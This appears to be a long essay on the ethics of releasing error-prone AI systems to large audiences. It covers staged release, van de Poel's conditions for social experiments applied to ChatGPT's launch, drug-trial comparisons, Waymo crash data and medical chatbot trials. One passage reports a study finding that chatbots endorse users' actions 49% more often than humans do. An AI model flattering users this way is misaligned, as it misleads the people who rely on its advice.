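The difference in treatment is therefore only partly justified. A label is enough when the error is a misnamed houseplant. For wrong doses and biased rankings, developers should have to show more before reaching a larger audience, even though nobody intends the harm. It seems better to restrict a release based on how serious an error is and how many people will encounter it than on whether somebody intended it.

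### Delay, privilege and competition

The loss from holding back a useful system grows with the number of people kept waiting, so a developer that admits a thousand and turns away a million may do more harm than good. Supporters of staging can reply that steps need not be long, since a million users will reveal frequent, easily recognized faults within days. Bias takes longer to study, weeks to years by Solaiman's estimate, and for some uses the delay will be substantial. A developer can shorten it by opening the system for low-risk uses first and keeping it out of hiring or medicine until the evidence is available.

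Staging may also favor people who are already well placed. Google first released Bard in two rich, English-speaking countries. Solaiman warns that researchers tend to share access within their own circles, and that limiting access leaves power with a few large companies whose staff rarely include the people most affected by AI. People who are left out miss the benefits and do not contribute to the evidence, so a trial among English speakers in California shows little about how a chatbot responds to people who write in Swahili.

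Early users get the errors as well as the benefits, so there is some reason to start with people who can recognize a mistake and recover from it. The unfairness comes from treating their experience as evidence about everyone. A developer can avoid this by including in each later stage the groups that the next release will reach, and by grading the system's answers to each group separately. This requires more testers and more languages, but without them the developer lacks the evidence it needs to continue.

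Competition is the hardest of these objections to answer in practice. After ChatGPT's success, Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The computer scientist Mark Riedl told the same reporters that public release had given OpenAI an advantage because users' feedback improved its models. Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought Google had been slow only because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. If Gebru is right, that would explain why Google became less cautious once a rival threatened its main business.

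Competition also weakens the moral case for waiting, but more for misuse than for errors. If a criminal can get an equally good tool elsewhere, a developer prevents little misuse by withholding its own. OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 partly because many others could train a similar model. Most people don't seek out a system's errors, however, so a competitor's release doesn't necessarily expose them to any. Someone who had never opened ChatGPT was in no danger from its mistakes in early 2023, and would not have seen AI-written answers in an ordinary Google search until Google added them.

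Developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing on conditions for release, and the history of GPT-2 is somewhat encouraging. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had yet released a full-size version. The makers of GROVER, a similar model, had also chosen to release it in steps. But Solaiman and colleagues found it hard even to learn what other laboratories were planning, and a group at Brown University published its own replica, partly to prove that it could. Much less money depended on language models then, so a voluntary agreement would probably be harder to keep today than a rule that applied to every company.

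## The case for treating release as an experiment on people

A developer that releases an unfinished AI system to learn from its use is like a doctor who tests a new drug on patients. Both expose people to risks that nobody fully understands yet. But the doctor must explain the trial to the patients, get their consent, submit the plan to outside reviewers and stop if the drug does too much harm. On the view that release is an experiment on people, a developer owes users and bystanders comparable protection, even if it adds users in careful steps.

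Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, treats release as an experiment on people in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Software companies now keep their products in "continual beta" and watch people use them. Taylor points out that the subjects often can't see the experiment, and that much regulation still makes them responsible for their own safety.

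### Asking for consent

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether an experiment is acceptable. When engineers can't identify each person at risk, they required that the information a rational person would need be widely available in understandable form, and that a group representing people with similar interests and risks consent on their behalf.

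The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, thinks consent is the wrong test for new technology. A company often can't find everyone its product will affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The information needed for a rational decision may also not exist, because nobody knows all the risks. Asking a representative group instead doesn't help much. If the group must be unanimous, each member still has a veto. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the people who voted no have consented.

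The veto is a serious problem for shared risks such as a nuclear accident, because one person's refusal would stop the plant for everyone. Wrong answers from a chatbot mostly reach one person at a time, so someone who refuses can stay away without affecting other users. An employer could likewise let each job applicant choose to have a person read their résumé. Consent is therefore more feasible for the errors of early AI systems than for the risks of many other technologies. The lack of information is harder to overcome, because a developer can tell users that its chatbot sometimes invents facts, but not how often it will be wrong about the things they will ask.

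### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel replaces consent with a broader framework based on four principles of medical ethics: do no harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence), respect people's autonomy, and be just. To find out what these require in practice, he labeled each article in three codes for research on human subjects with the principles behind it. The codes were the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, and the approval criteria in the Common Rule, which governs much research in the United States. The four principles covered nearly everything, but he added the label "responsibility" for two articles that specify who has a duty.

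He then grouped similar obligations and asked what each would mean for a new technology. Some, such as the duties to monitor an experiment and to stop it if necessary, carried over almost unchanged. But medical codes also require a trial's benefits to outweigh its risks, and nobody can weigh risks that are still unknown, so van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. Instead of individual consent, he requires that subjects be informed, be able to influence the experiment and be able to leave it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. A majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, so he adds conditions on vulnerable subjects, fair distribution and compensation.

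His fifth condition, "consciously scaling up to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning", bears most directly on the number of users. It comes from political philosophy rather than medicine. Karl Popper argued that reformers should try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their mistakes. Van de Poel connects this with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. Once they know, it is often too entrenched to change easily. A chatbot that gains 100 million users in two months may become entrenched before its developer has learned much about it.

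"Consciously" means that somebody decides to admit more people, so growth that comes only from the product's popularity does not satisfy the condition. The condition's two aims can also conflict, since a small audience limits harm but may not reveal rare errors. Van de Poel doesn't specify how large the steps should be. One sensible reading is that a developer should choose the smallest audience from which it can learn what it needs to know next. That number rises as the remaining faults become rarer, so the condition allows growth but requires a reason for each increase.

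Developers who practice staged release usually make this decision themselves. Under van de Poel's framework, the people exposed to the risks have some influence over it, and someone other than the developer has to approve it.

### ChatGPT's launch under the conditions

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a good test case because the company meant to learn from it. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) quotes the company's approach as "deploy, get feedback, and refine". The table applies shortened versions of van de Poel's conditions to the launch.

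| Condition | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks remains | Probably fails | OpenAI tested the system first, but could also have used a waitlist |
| 2. Someone monitors the effects and respects privacy | Partly met | Users could rate answers, but they miss many errors |
| 3. The developer can and will change or stop the system | Met | OpenAI ran the model itself and kept revising it |
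| 4. The developer contains risks as far as is reasonable | Unclear | Outsiders can't tell how much more OpenAI could have done |
| 5. The audience grows by deliberate steps | Fails | OpenAI set no limit, and a million people joined in five days |
| 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in | Partly met | OpenAI could replace the model, but schools and companies soon had to adapt to it |
| 7. The experiment does not weaken society's resilience | Unclear | This depends on whether people keep other ways of checking facts |
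| 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits | Met | Many people could expect help with writing and programming |
| 9. Responsibilities are clear | Probably fails | By one account, some safety staff did not know about the launch |
| 10. Subjects have information about the experiment | Partly met | OpenAI warned users, but the warning did not reach bystanders |
| 11. A democratically legitimate body approves | Fails | OpenAI decided alone |
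| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Mostly fails | Users could rate answers, but had no say in when to expand or stop |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met | Users could leave, but bystanders could not |
| 14. Vulnerable subjects have extra protection or benefit | Unclear | With open sign-up, it is hard to know who is vulnerable |
| 15. Risks and benefits fall fairly | Unclear | Judging this would require error rates for each group |
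| 16. Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Probably fails | Some wrong answers do lasting harm, and the launch came with no plan for compensation |

Van de Poel warns against using the conditions as a checklist. They are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a developer that fails to meet one needs to justify the failure. OpenAI can partly justify failing the fifth condition, because its staff had expected far fewer users. That may excuse launching without a cap on users, but not continuing without one after reaching a million. A cap would also have made several other conditions easier to meet, because a developer can inform, monitor and compensate a known group of 100,000 people much more easily than an unlimited public.

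Google's release of AI Overviews would meet some conditions better than OpenAI's release did, and others worse. Google first tested the summaries on people who had signed up, then made them a default, so it enlarged the audience more deliberately than OpenAI did. But after that change, people became subjects just by searching the web, and many probably didn't know they were taking part in anything they could leave.

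The conditions on monitoring assume that a developer can act on what it learns. Mollen (2025) doubts this in *LLMs beyond the lab*, because a language model can't be redesigned after each complaint as a toaster can. That seems too pessimistic about developers, since OpenAI used feedback on ChatGPT's false answers in training GPT-4. But Mollen is right about organizations that only pay for access to a model. If a school tests a chatbot on its students and finds that the chatbot marks some of them unfairly, the school can change how it uses the chatbot or stop using it, but it can't correct the model.

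Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, extends his view to AI. He recommends storing earlier versions of a system so that people can return to one if the system develops badly. He considers it unrealistic to demand that every consequence of using AI be reversible.

### Three narrower demands

Sixteen conditions are a lot to ask of a company releasing a chatbot. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) propose only three, and limit them to "safety-critical" technology, meaning anything whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The definition covers harm from normal use as well as from malfunctions. They say they are not calling for randomized trials or for onerous testing before every release.

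Millar and Heppner first demand more robust consent. Subjects should know that they are part of an experiment, what it is for and what risks are foreseeable, and should have a meaningful chance to opt out. The main example is a study that Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published in 2014. The researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users, analyzed the emotional content of what those users wrote, and concluded that emotions can spread through a feed. When critics objected, the researchers replied that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Millar and Heppner reject that defense and think typical license agreements fall short of informed consent.

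The warnings on chatbots also fall short, because they usually don't explain the purpose of the experiment and bystanders never see them. Raicu, in *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, observed in April 2023 that companies seemed to hope the word "experimental" would work as a talisman. Discord, a chat platform, had used the word when warning that its new chatbot might give biased or harmful answers. Bloomberg had reported that, according to some Google employees, the company's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment. Raicu imagined a company releasing woolly mammoths into city neighborhoods and porcelain shops, arguing that a zoo would not give a complete picture of how they behave. If a product is an experiment, calling it one does not reduce what the company owes the people it experiments on.

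The second demand is to keep existing safeguards in place. In a medical trial, patients must normally get at least the best proven treatment. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber's software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the distracted backup driver did not brake in time. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system to avoid erratic driving, and a safety researcher thought that system might have saved her. Because Herzberg was a bystander, a requirement to keep existing safeguards would have covered her, while a consent form for Uber's drivers or passengers could not.

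Organizations that try an AI system while it still makes errors should keep the human checks they already have. A hospital that tries a chatbot for questions about medicines should not remove the pharmacist who used to check the answers, and an employer that tries automated ranking should keep someone reading applications. For bystanders, this is more useful than consent because it protects people even when they don't know a test is going on.

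The third demand is for robust reporting of adverse events, the harmful reactions that drug companies have to report. Developers could agree to halt a test when harm passed a threshold, or publish the known side effects so that people could make an informed choice. Millar and Heppner cite internal research on Instagram that Meta kept secret until a whistleblower released it in 2021. In it, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram deepened the bad feelings they already had about their bodies. They also cite 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal, involving Tesla's automated driving features, many of which the company labels "beta". Reports like these reveal problems, but a count of crashes doesn't show whether the software is more dangerous than human drivers.

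### The comparison with drug trials

Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then on up to a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands, before regulators decide whether to approve it. Each phase exposes more people than the last because the earlier phases have made serious harm less likely. A company that skips the small trials may discover a side effect only after it has reached the whole market. This happened with thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Millar and Heppner add that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when delay was very harmful, people insisted on safety tests before vaccines were widely used.

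Software differs from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. A developer can replace a faulty model overnight for every user, whereas a drug company has to recall pills from pharmacies and homes. But a model can also reach an enormous audience overnight, and a fast correction makes up for this only if the developer discovers the fault quickly. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one user in 100,000 each day, and the developer takes ten days to notice and one more to correct it. With a thousand users, probably nobody gets the answer, though the developer may never find the fault. With 100 million users, 11,000 people get it. Correcting the fault in an hour instead of a day would spare fewer than a thousand of them.

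Because models are easy to replace, evidence about them also goes out of date. A drug sold in a pharmacy is the same substance that was tested in its last trial, but a chatbot's developer may change the model several times a year, and a trial of one version is only partial evidence about the next. The phases of drug trials are worth copying, but they would need to be shorter for AI, because developers couldn't correct the errors that trials revealed if every update had to go through years of testing.

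Drug trials also have limits. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, points out that they use selected subjects in controlled settings, so the results may not hold for ordinary patients. She also notes that small, short trials miss harms that are subtle or slow to appear. Even a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Trials are also experiments on people, since "someone has to go first". Meyer still favors trials before release where a product is likely enough to do significant harm. She adds that digital products are quick and cheap to test, which gives their makers more reason to test them before release.

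### Whether every new product is an experiment

One reply is that releasing AI is not special. *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015) quotes an op-ed in which Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argue that companies "experiment" on us whenever they introduce a product without knowing its consequences. Facebook did so when it started, long before its study of emotions. If every new phone and school timetable is an experiment, requiring a review board for each seems absurd.

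Van de Poel answers that a technology is experimental only while people have limited experience of operating it. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, from Cleveland State University, describes even a new bridge as experimental to some degree. Treating experimentation as a matter of degree seems right, but then calling a release an experiment can't settle what the developer owes people. Those obligations have to depend on how serious the possible harm is, how little anyone knows about it and how many people will be exposed.

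Mollen cites other critics who think the concept has become too broad to be useful, or that it is irrelevant to whether a technology is acceptable. The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a related objection, that the approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Van de Poel replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), and he does want to ask instead whether it is acceptable to experiment with the technology in society. His question is better for dealing with early errors, because we can decide whether a chatbot with known faults may go from a million users to a hundred million this month without deciding whether chatbots are acceptable in general.

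### Objecting to the test but not the product

Meyer argues that people worry about the wrong thing. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users version A and others version B to find out which works better. People often condemn such tests even though they would have accepted either version for everyone, which she calls the A/B illusion. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she recalls that Facebook's ordinary news feed had caused no comparable outrage, although nobody knew how it affected users' moods. Academic studies disagreed about whether cheerful or gloomy posts did more harm, and Meyer thinks Facebook would have shirked its responsibility if it hadn't tried to find out.

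*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by giving doctors a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director would put it on badges, some that the director would put it on posters, and others that the director would assign patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. No scenario mentioned consent, but 18% of the participants who read about experiments complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

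*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) reanalyzed seven scenarios and found that the effect disappeared. It argued that people may dislike a test simply because they dislike one of its options, so researchers should compare each person's rating of the test with their rating of the option they like less. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people rated both options and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test still scored below the option that each person liked least. The exception was the design of self-driving cars, where 42% ranked the test as the best choice. In 2023, Mazar and colleagues called the effect neither generalizable nor robust, but *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) answered that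 Mazar's team had itself replicated it. The effect probably exists in some settings, but it was weakest in the scenario closest to releasing AI.

If it is real, people who object to a test but accept an untested release are being inconsistent, but they could become consistent by objecting to both. Meyer recognizes this and allows that companies should sometimes not impose an untested product at all. She limits her defense to low-risk tests whose subjects stand to benefit from the results. She also thinks that Facebook should have sought an independent review and told its subjects afterwards.

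Her argument therefore counts against the version of the experimental view that requires a developer to get permission to measure a system's effects but not to release it. That version would give developers a reason not to measure. A developer that gives a new model to a random 1% of its users and compares the errors they encounter with everyone else's exposes fewer people and learns more than one that switches everybody at once. People need protection because they are exposed to a poorly understood risk, whether or not anyone is measuring it.

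### Proposals for review and approval

Existing rules on experiments mostly apply to studies and tests. Mollen notes that university researchers generally need ethical review to study people, while companies often don't. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who test high-risk systems in the real world outside special supervised programs must obtain informed consent, protect vulnerable people and register a plan. They have other duties when they put such a system on the market, but they don't need informed consent from each user, so a trial with a thousand people can require consent when a release to millions doesn't.

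Mollen considers two remedies, which he thinks are compatible. Governments can make ethical review mandatory, which gives companies a concrete incentive but may encourage them to treat the review as a formality. Researchers can also learn to reflect on their own practice through training and voluntary advice, but the public has little protection if they fail to do so. Any group that reviews a release should include outsiders. Meyer explains that research boards in the United States need at least one member from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist, because researchers are poorly placed to judge their own projects.

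A stricter proposal is to copy drug regulation and forbid release until a regulator approves the system. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These devices are sold for a medical purpose. General chatbots have usually not needed such approval, even though people ask them about their medicines.

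Nobody has much experience of running society-wide experiments responsibly. Van de Poel calls for new institutions to do it, and according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, no institution has formally tried the approach. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would not cover a weak chatbot with a billion users, and neither would an approval requirement for frontier models. Drug regulators consider how many people are exposed at every phase. A rule closer to theirs would require an outside review before a system of any strength went from, say, a million users to a hundred million. The reviewers would look at the errors found so far, the safeguards still in place and the plan for stopping. They would still have to decide which later updates change the system enough to need another review.

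## The case for comparing errors with what people would otherwise use

Drug regulators count a new drug's side effects, but they also ask whether patients would do better without it. Some defenders of early release ask the same about AI. Releasing a chatbot that gets one medical question in twenty wrong protects its users if they would otherwise have guessed and been wrong half the time. On this view, an error rate makes a release impermissible only if people would have done better without the system.

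The World Economic Forum's *Ethical dilemmas should not halt the rollout of AI* argued in 2017 that rejecting imperfect AI for its ethical problems might itself be unethical if the AI could improve on existing conditions in India. More than 140,000 people were dying on Indian roads every year, and rural areas were short of doctors.

### Why the number of users seems to cancel out

Suppose that each use of a system brings an expected benefit *b* and an expected harm *h*, both measured against the baseline. *N* uses are then worth *N*(*b* − *h*). More uses make the total gain or loss larger but can't turn one into the other. The system is therefore worth releasing to one person or to a million if *b* is greater than *h*, and the developer shouldn't release it to anyone if *h* is greater.

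Comparing a system's errors with those of what people would otherwise use is a serious challenge to any fixed limit on the number of wrong answers. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot ten medical questions a week, and it gets one in a thousand dangerously wrong. That is 10,000 dangerous answers a week. If the same people would have got two in a thousand dangerously wrong by searching the web, the chatbot has halved the number from 20,000. A developer that held it back to stay under a limit of ten a week would leave people with the higher number.

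The reasoning holds only if the millionth use brings the same benefit and harm as the first. Harm may grow faster than use when many people act on the same wrong answer. The developer also has to know that *b* is greater than *h*. If it is mistaken, the damage grows with the number of users.

### RAND's model of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case, because governments already count crashes and the alternative is clearly human drivers. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, compared two policies. One would let companies sell self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The other would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer.

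Users of their model supply assumptions about how fast people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve. The model then estimates how many people would die each year with and without the cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and the table shows two from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Sell when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
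|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though the later cars are much safer from the start and spread faster. One reason is that people keep driving themselves for another 20 years. The cars also improve with the miles they travel, so selling them early makes them safer sooner. In the early-sale scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before any cars go on sale in the other scenario.

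Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the researchers' finding that the 10% policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, and in the short term under nearly all. This is not very surprising, because both policies admit only cars that are already safer than people. Waiting for better cars therefore loses lives unless the wait makes those cars spread or improve much faster.

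Nobody yet knew whether such cars would exist. Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of Consumer Watchdog, had called the promised reduction in deaths "simply speculation" that June, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra did not recommend the 10% threshold outright. She thought that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND also pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached either standard. It disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report.

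### What the crash data show

No company did what the early-sale scenario describes. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and then added cities one at a time.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas. Waymo has to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

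Waymo calculates that, over 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Several research groups using different methods have found lower crash rates for Waymo, so its advantage over the average driver on city streets seems well supported. The advantage is less certain for the rarest and worst crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate, but someone who drives sober and carefully gains less by switching.

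These results support RAND's assumption that self-driving cars could become much safer than people. They don't show that selling cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would have been right, because nobody tried it. They also weaken the argument that cars must be sold widely early on to improve, since Waymo reached its 68% advantage while driving about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same places. Slow growth may still have led to more deaths, since human drivers in these areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over those years.

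Both sets of figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. In June 2026 it recalled all 3,871 cars that used one version of its system because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). On November 5 three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone. Six days later California called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody was hurt, and the cars still carry passengers on surface streets.

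California's decision is consistent with the baseline argument. A good record on city streets supports driving there, but it is little evidence about driving on freeways. Similarly, a developer that shows its chatbot explains algebra better than a web search has not shown that the chatbot should answer questions about drug doses.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, goes further. He told Sataua that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. If that is a moral requirement, it contradicts the claim that scale cancels out. It makes more sense as a prediction about what the public will accept, which some evidence supports. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes shut down the driverless programs of Uber and its competitor Cruise, though Waymo kept growing.

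In The House of Ethics' *AIs and the principle of proportionate benefits*, the researcher Daniele Proverbio proposes an even stricter standard, under which each manufacturer should cause no more fatal accidents than one ordinary driver. He imagines self-driving cars cutting Britain's annual road deaths from 1,600 to 960. With five manufacturers, each would be responsible for 192 deaths a year, so all of them would fail the standard. But it would then rule out cars that would save 640 lives a year, only because a few companies, rather than millions of drivers, would be responsible for the remaining deaths.

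### What chatbot users would have done instead

It is much harder to say what a chatbot replaces. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect on its users depends on what they would have done otherwise. His main example is a study in *Science*, which found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did and concluded that this flattery was harmful. The humans in that comparison were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Someone who has just quarreled with a colleague is more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, who may be at least as flattering as the chatbot.

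Tappin finds the same pattern in research on factual beliefs. In two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better or worse than people who searched the web. When researchers compared chatbots with material written by scientific bodies, the results were mixed, and chatbot users were sometimes less accurate. Tappin acknowledges that most of this work used older models.

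Many published error rates come with no baseline. The start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews for 4,326 searches, using a set of deliberately tricky factual questions, and found 91% of them correct in February 2026. Google disputed the method. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study did not examine whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 9% error rate is an argument against the feature.

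Medical researchers have made the comparison directly, and three trials from 2026 came out quite differently.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants had to use one of three chatbot models, while the others could use whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them named one in less than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. The groups were about equally good at deciding whether to stay home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

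In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, the finding shows that a developer has to compare how well people do with and without its model, not just the model's test score with a doctor's or a search engine's.

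The alternative in Bean and colleagues' trial was also realistic. A 2025 survey of US residents, *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, found that most still turned first to a search engine with health questions.

The second trial tested AI as a check on professionals. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range was from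 13 fewer failures to one more. The officers with AI kept better records and more often chose an appropriate treatment plan. Reviewers rated about 4% of 1,000 sampled pieces of the AI's advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The range shows why it matters that the developer knows whether *b* is greater than *h*. For a million similar patients, the range is from 13,000 fewer failures to 1,000 more. The evidence leans toward a benefit, and a health service could reasonably expand the program on that basis. But a trial of almost 10,000 patients could not rule out a small harm, and the researchers note that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

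The smallest of the three trials produced the result most favorable to AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students knew enough medicine to describe a case and judge the reply, which may be why they gained much more than the public did in Britain.

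### Different baselines, and baselines that get worse

An AI system can reduce errors on average and still leave some users much worse off, because people have different alternatives. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of questions about medicines wrong. People who have nobody to ask get 20% wrong on their own, while people who ask a pharmacist get 1% wrong. If the second group stops asking the pharmacist and uses the chatbot instead, then for every 100 questions from each group, the chatbot prevents 15 errors in the first and adds four in the second. It causes more errors than it prevents if fewer than about one in five users have nobody to ask.

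So a release can be good for the first thousand users and bad for the next million, even if the chatbot's error rate stays the same. A charity might first offer the chatbot to people in villages without a pharmacy. If the developer then puts it on every phone, most of the new users may already have had a better source. The developer needs to know what the new users rely on now before each expansion.

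The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Pedestrians never chose Waymo, but by the company's figures its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. When an employer uses a chatbot to rank résumés, the employer saves time while applicants bear the errors. Adding up *b* and *h* treats these cases alike and leaves open the moral question of whether one person's benefit can justify another's harm.

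A successful system can also worsen the alternatives it is compared with. The Decoder argues that Google's AI Overviews keep readers from visiting the websites they draw on, undermining the publishers' income. Google has denied that the feature reduces traffic, but has not released figures. If publishers did close, ordinary search results would get worse and the AI summaries would compare better with them, even though nobody would be better informed. In Tappin's more personal example, the friend you would have called is busy talking to a chatbot.

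The right comparison is with a baseline that the system has not changed, but nobody can observe that baseline directly. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as asking people to keep diaries or to give up chatbots for a while. These methods would reveal a lot about individual habits, but a person who gives up chatbots for a month still lives among people who use them and searches a web that chatbots have changed.

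### Whether a safer version could have come first

If a system beats the baseline, releasing it is better than never releasing it, but developers usually have other options, such as improving it first. Suppose people get 8% of their answers wrong with web search and 5% wrong with a new chatbot, and another month of work would reduce the chatbot's error rate to 3%. If the developer will do that work anyway, releasing now is better than waiting, because users make fewer errors in the meantime. Waiting may be better if a release would distract the developer from that work, or if people would keep relying on what they learned from the less accurate version. RAND's model is more useful here than most baseline arguments because it compares early release with later release.

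Sometimes the developer could offer a safer version immediately, by adding a check or blocking questions that the system handles badly. In those cases, the fact that web search is worse is a poor defense. A carmaker can't excuse leaving out seat belts by showing that its cars are safer than motorcycles. Someone harmed by an error has a fair complaint if a check that would have been easy to add would have caught it, even if users as a whole are better off.

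The number of users matters because a developer pays for many corrections only once, however many people benefit. Suppose a check costs $1 million to build and prevents harm worth one cent per user each year. With a thousand users, it prevents $10 of harm a year, and few people would blame the developer for leaving it out. With a billion users, it prevents $10 million a year, and leaving it out is hard to defend. Delaying release also prevents more harm when there are more users, but it makes people lose more benefits too. Having more users therefore requires a developer to spend more on preventing errors, but does not by itself require a longer delay.

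## How total harm grows with the number of users

The number of users cancels out only if total harm grows in proportion to use, as it roughly does for many errors. Harm may grow faster than use because one fault in a widely used system can mislead a great many people at once. It may also grow more slowly, because a large number of users can find a fault sooner.

### A formula for expected harm

Over any period, the harm a developer should expect from a system's errors is

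expected harm = users × uses per user × error rate × share of errors acted on × average severity.

The first two factors multiply to give exposure. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot ten questions a week, and it gets 2% of them wrong. People act on one wrong answer in 20 and lose $5 on average when they do. That makes 200,000 wrong answers a week, 10,000 of them acted on, and a loss of $50,000. With a billion users and nothing else changed, the total loss is $50 million a week, though each user still loses five cents a week on average.

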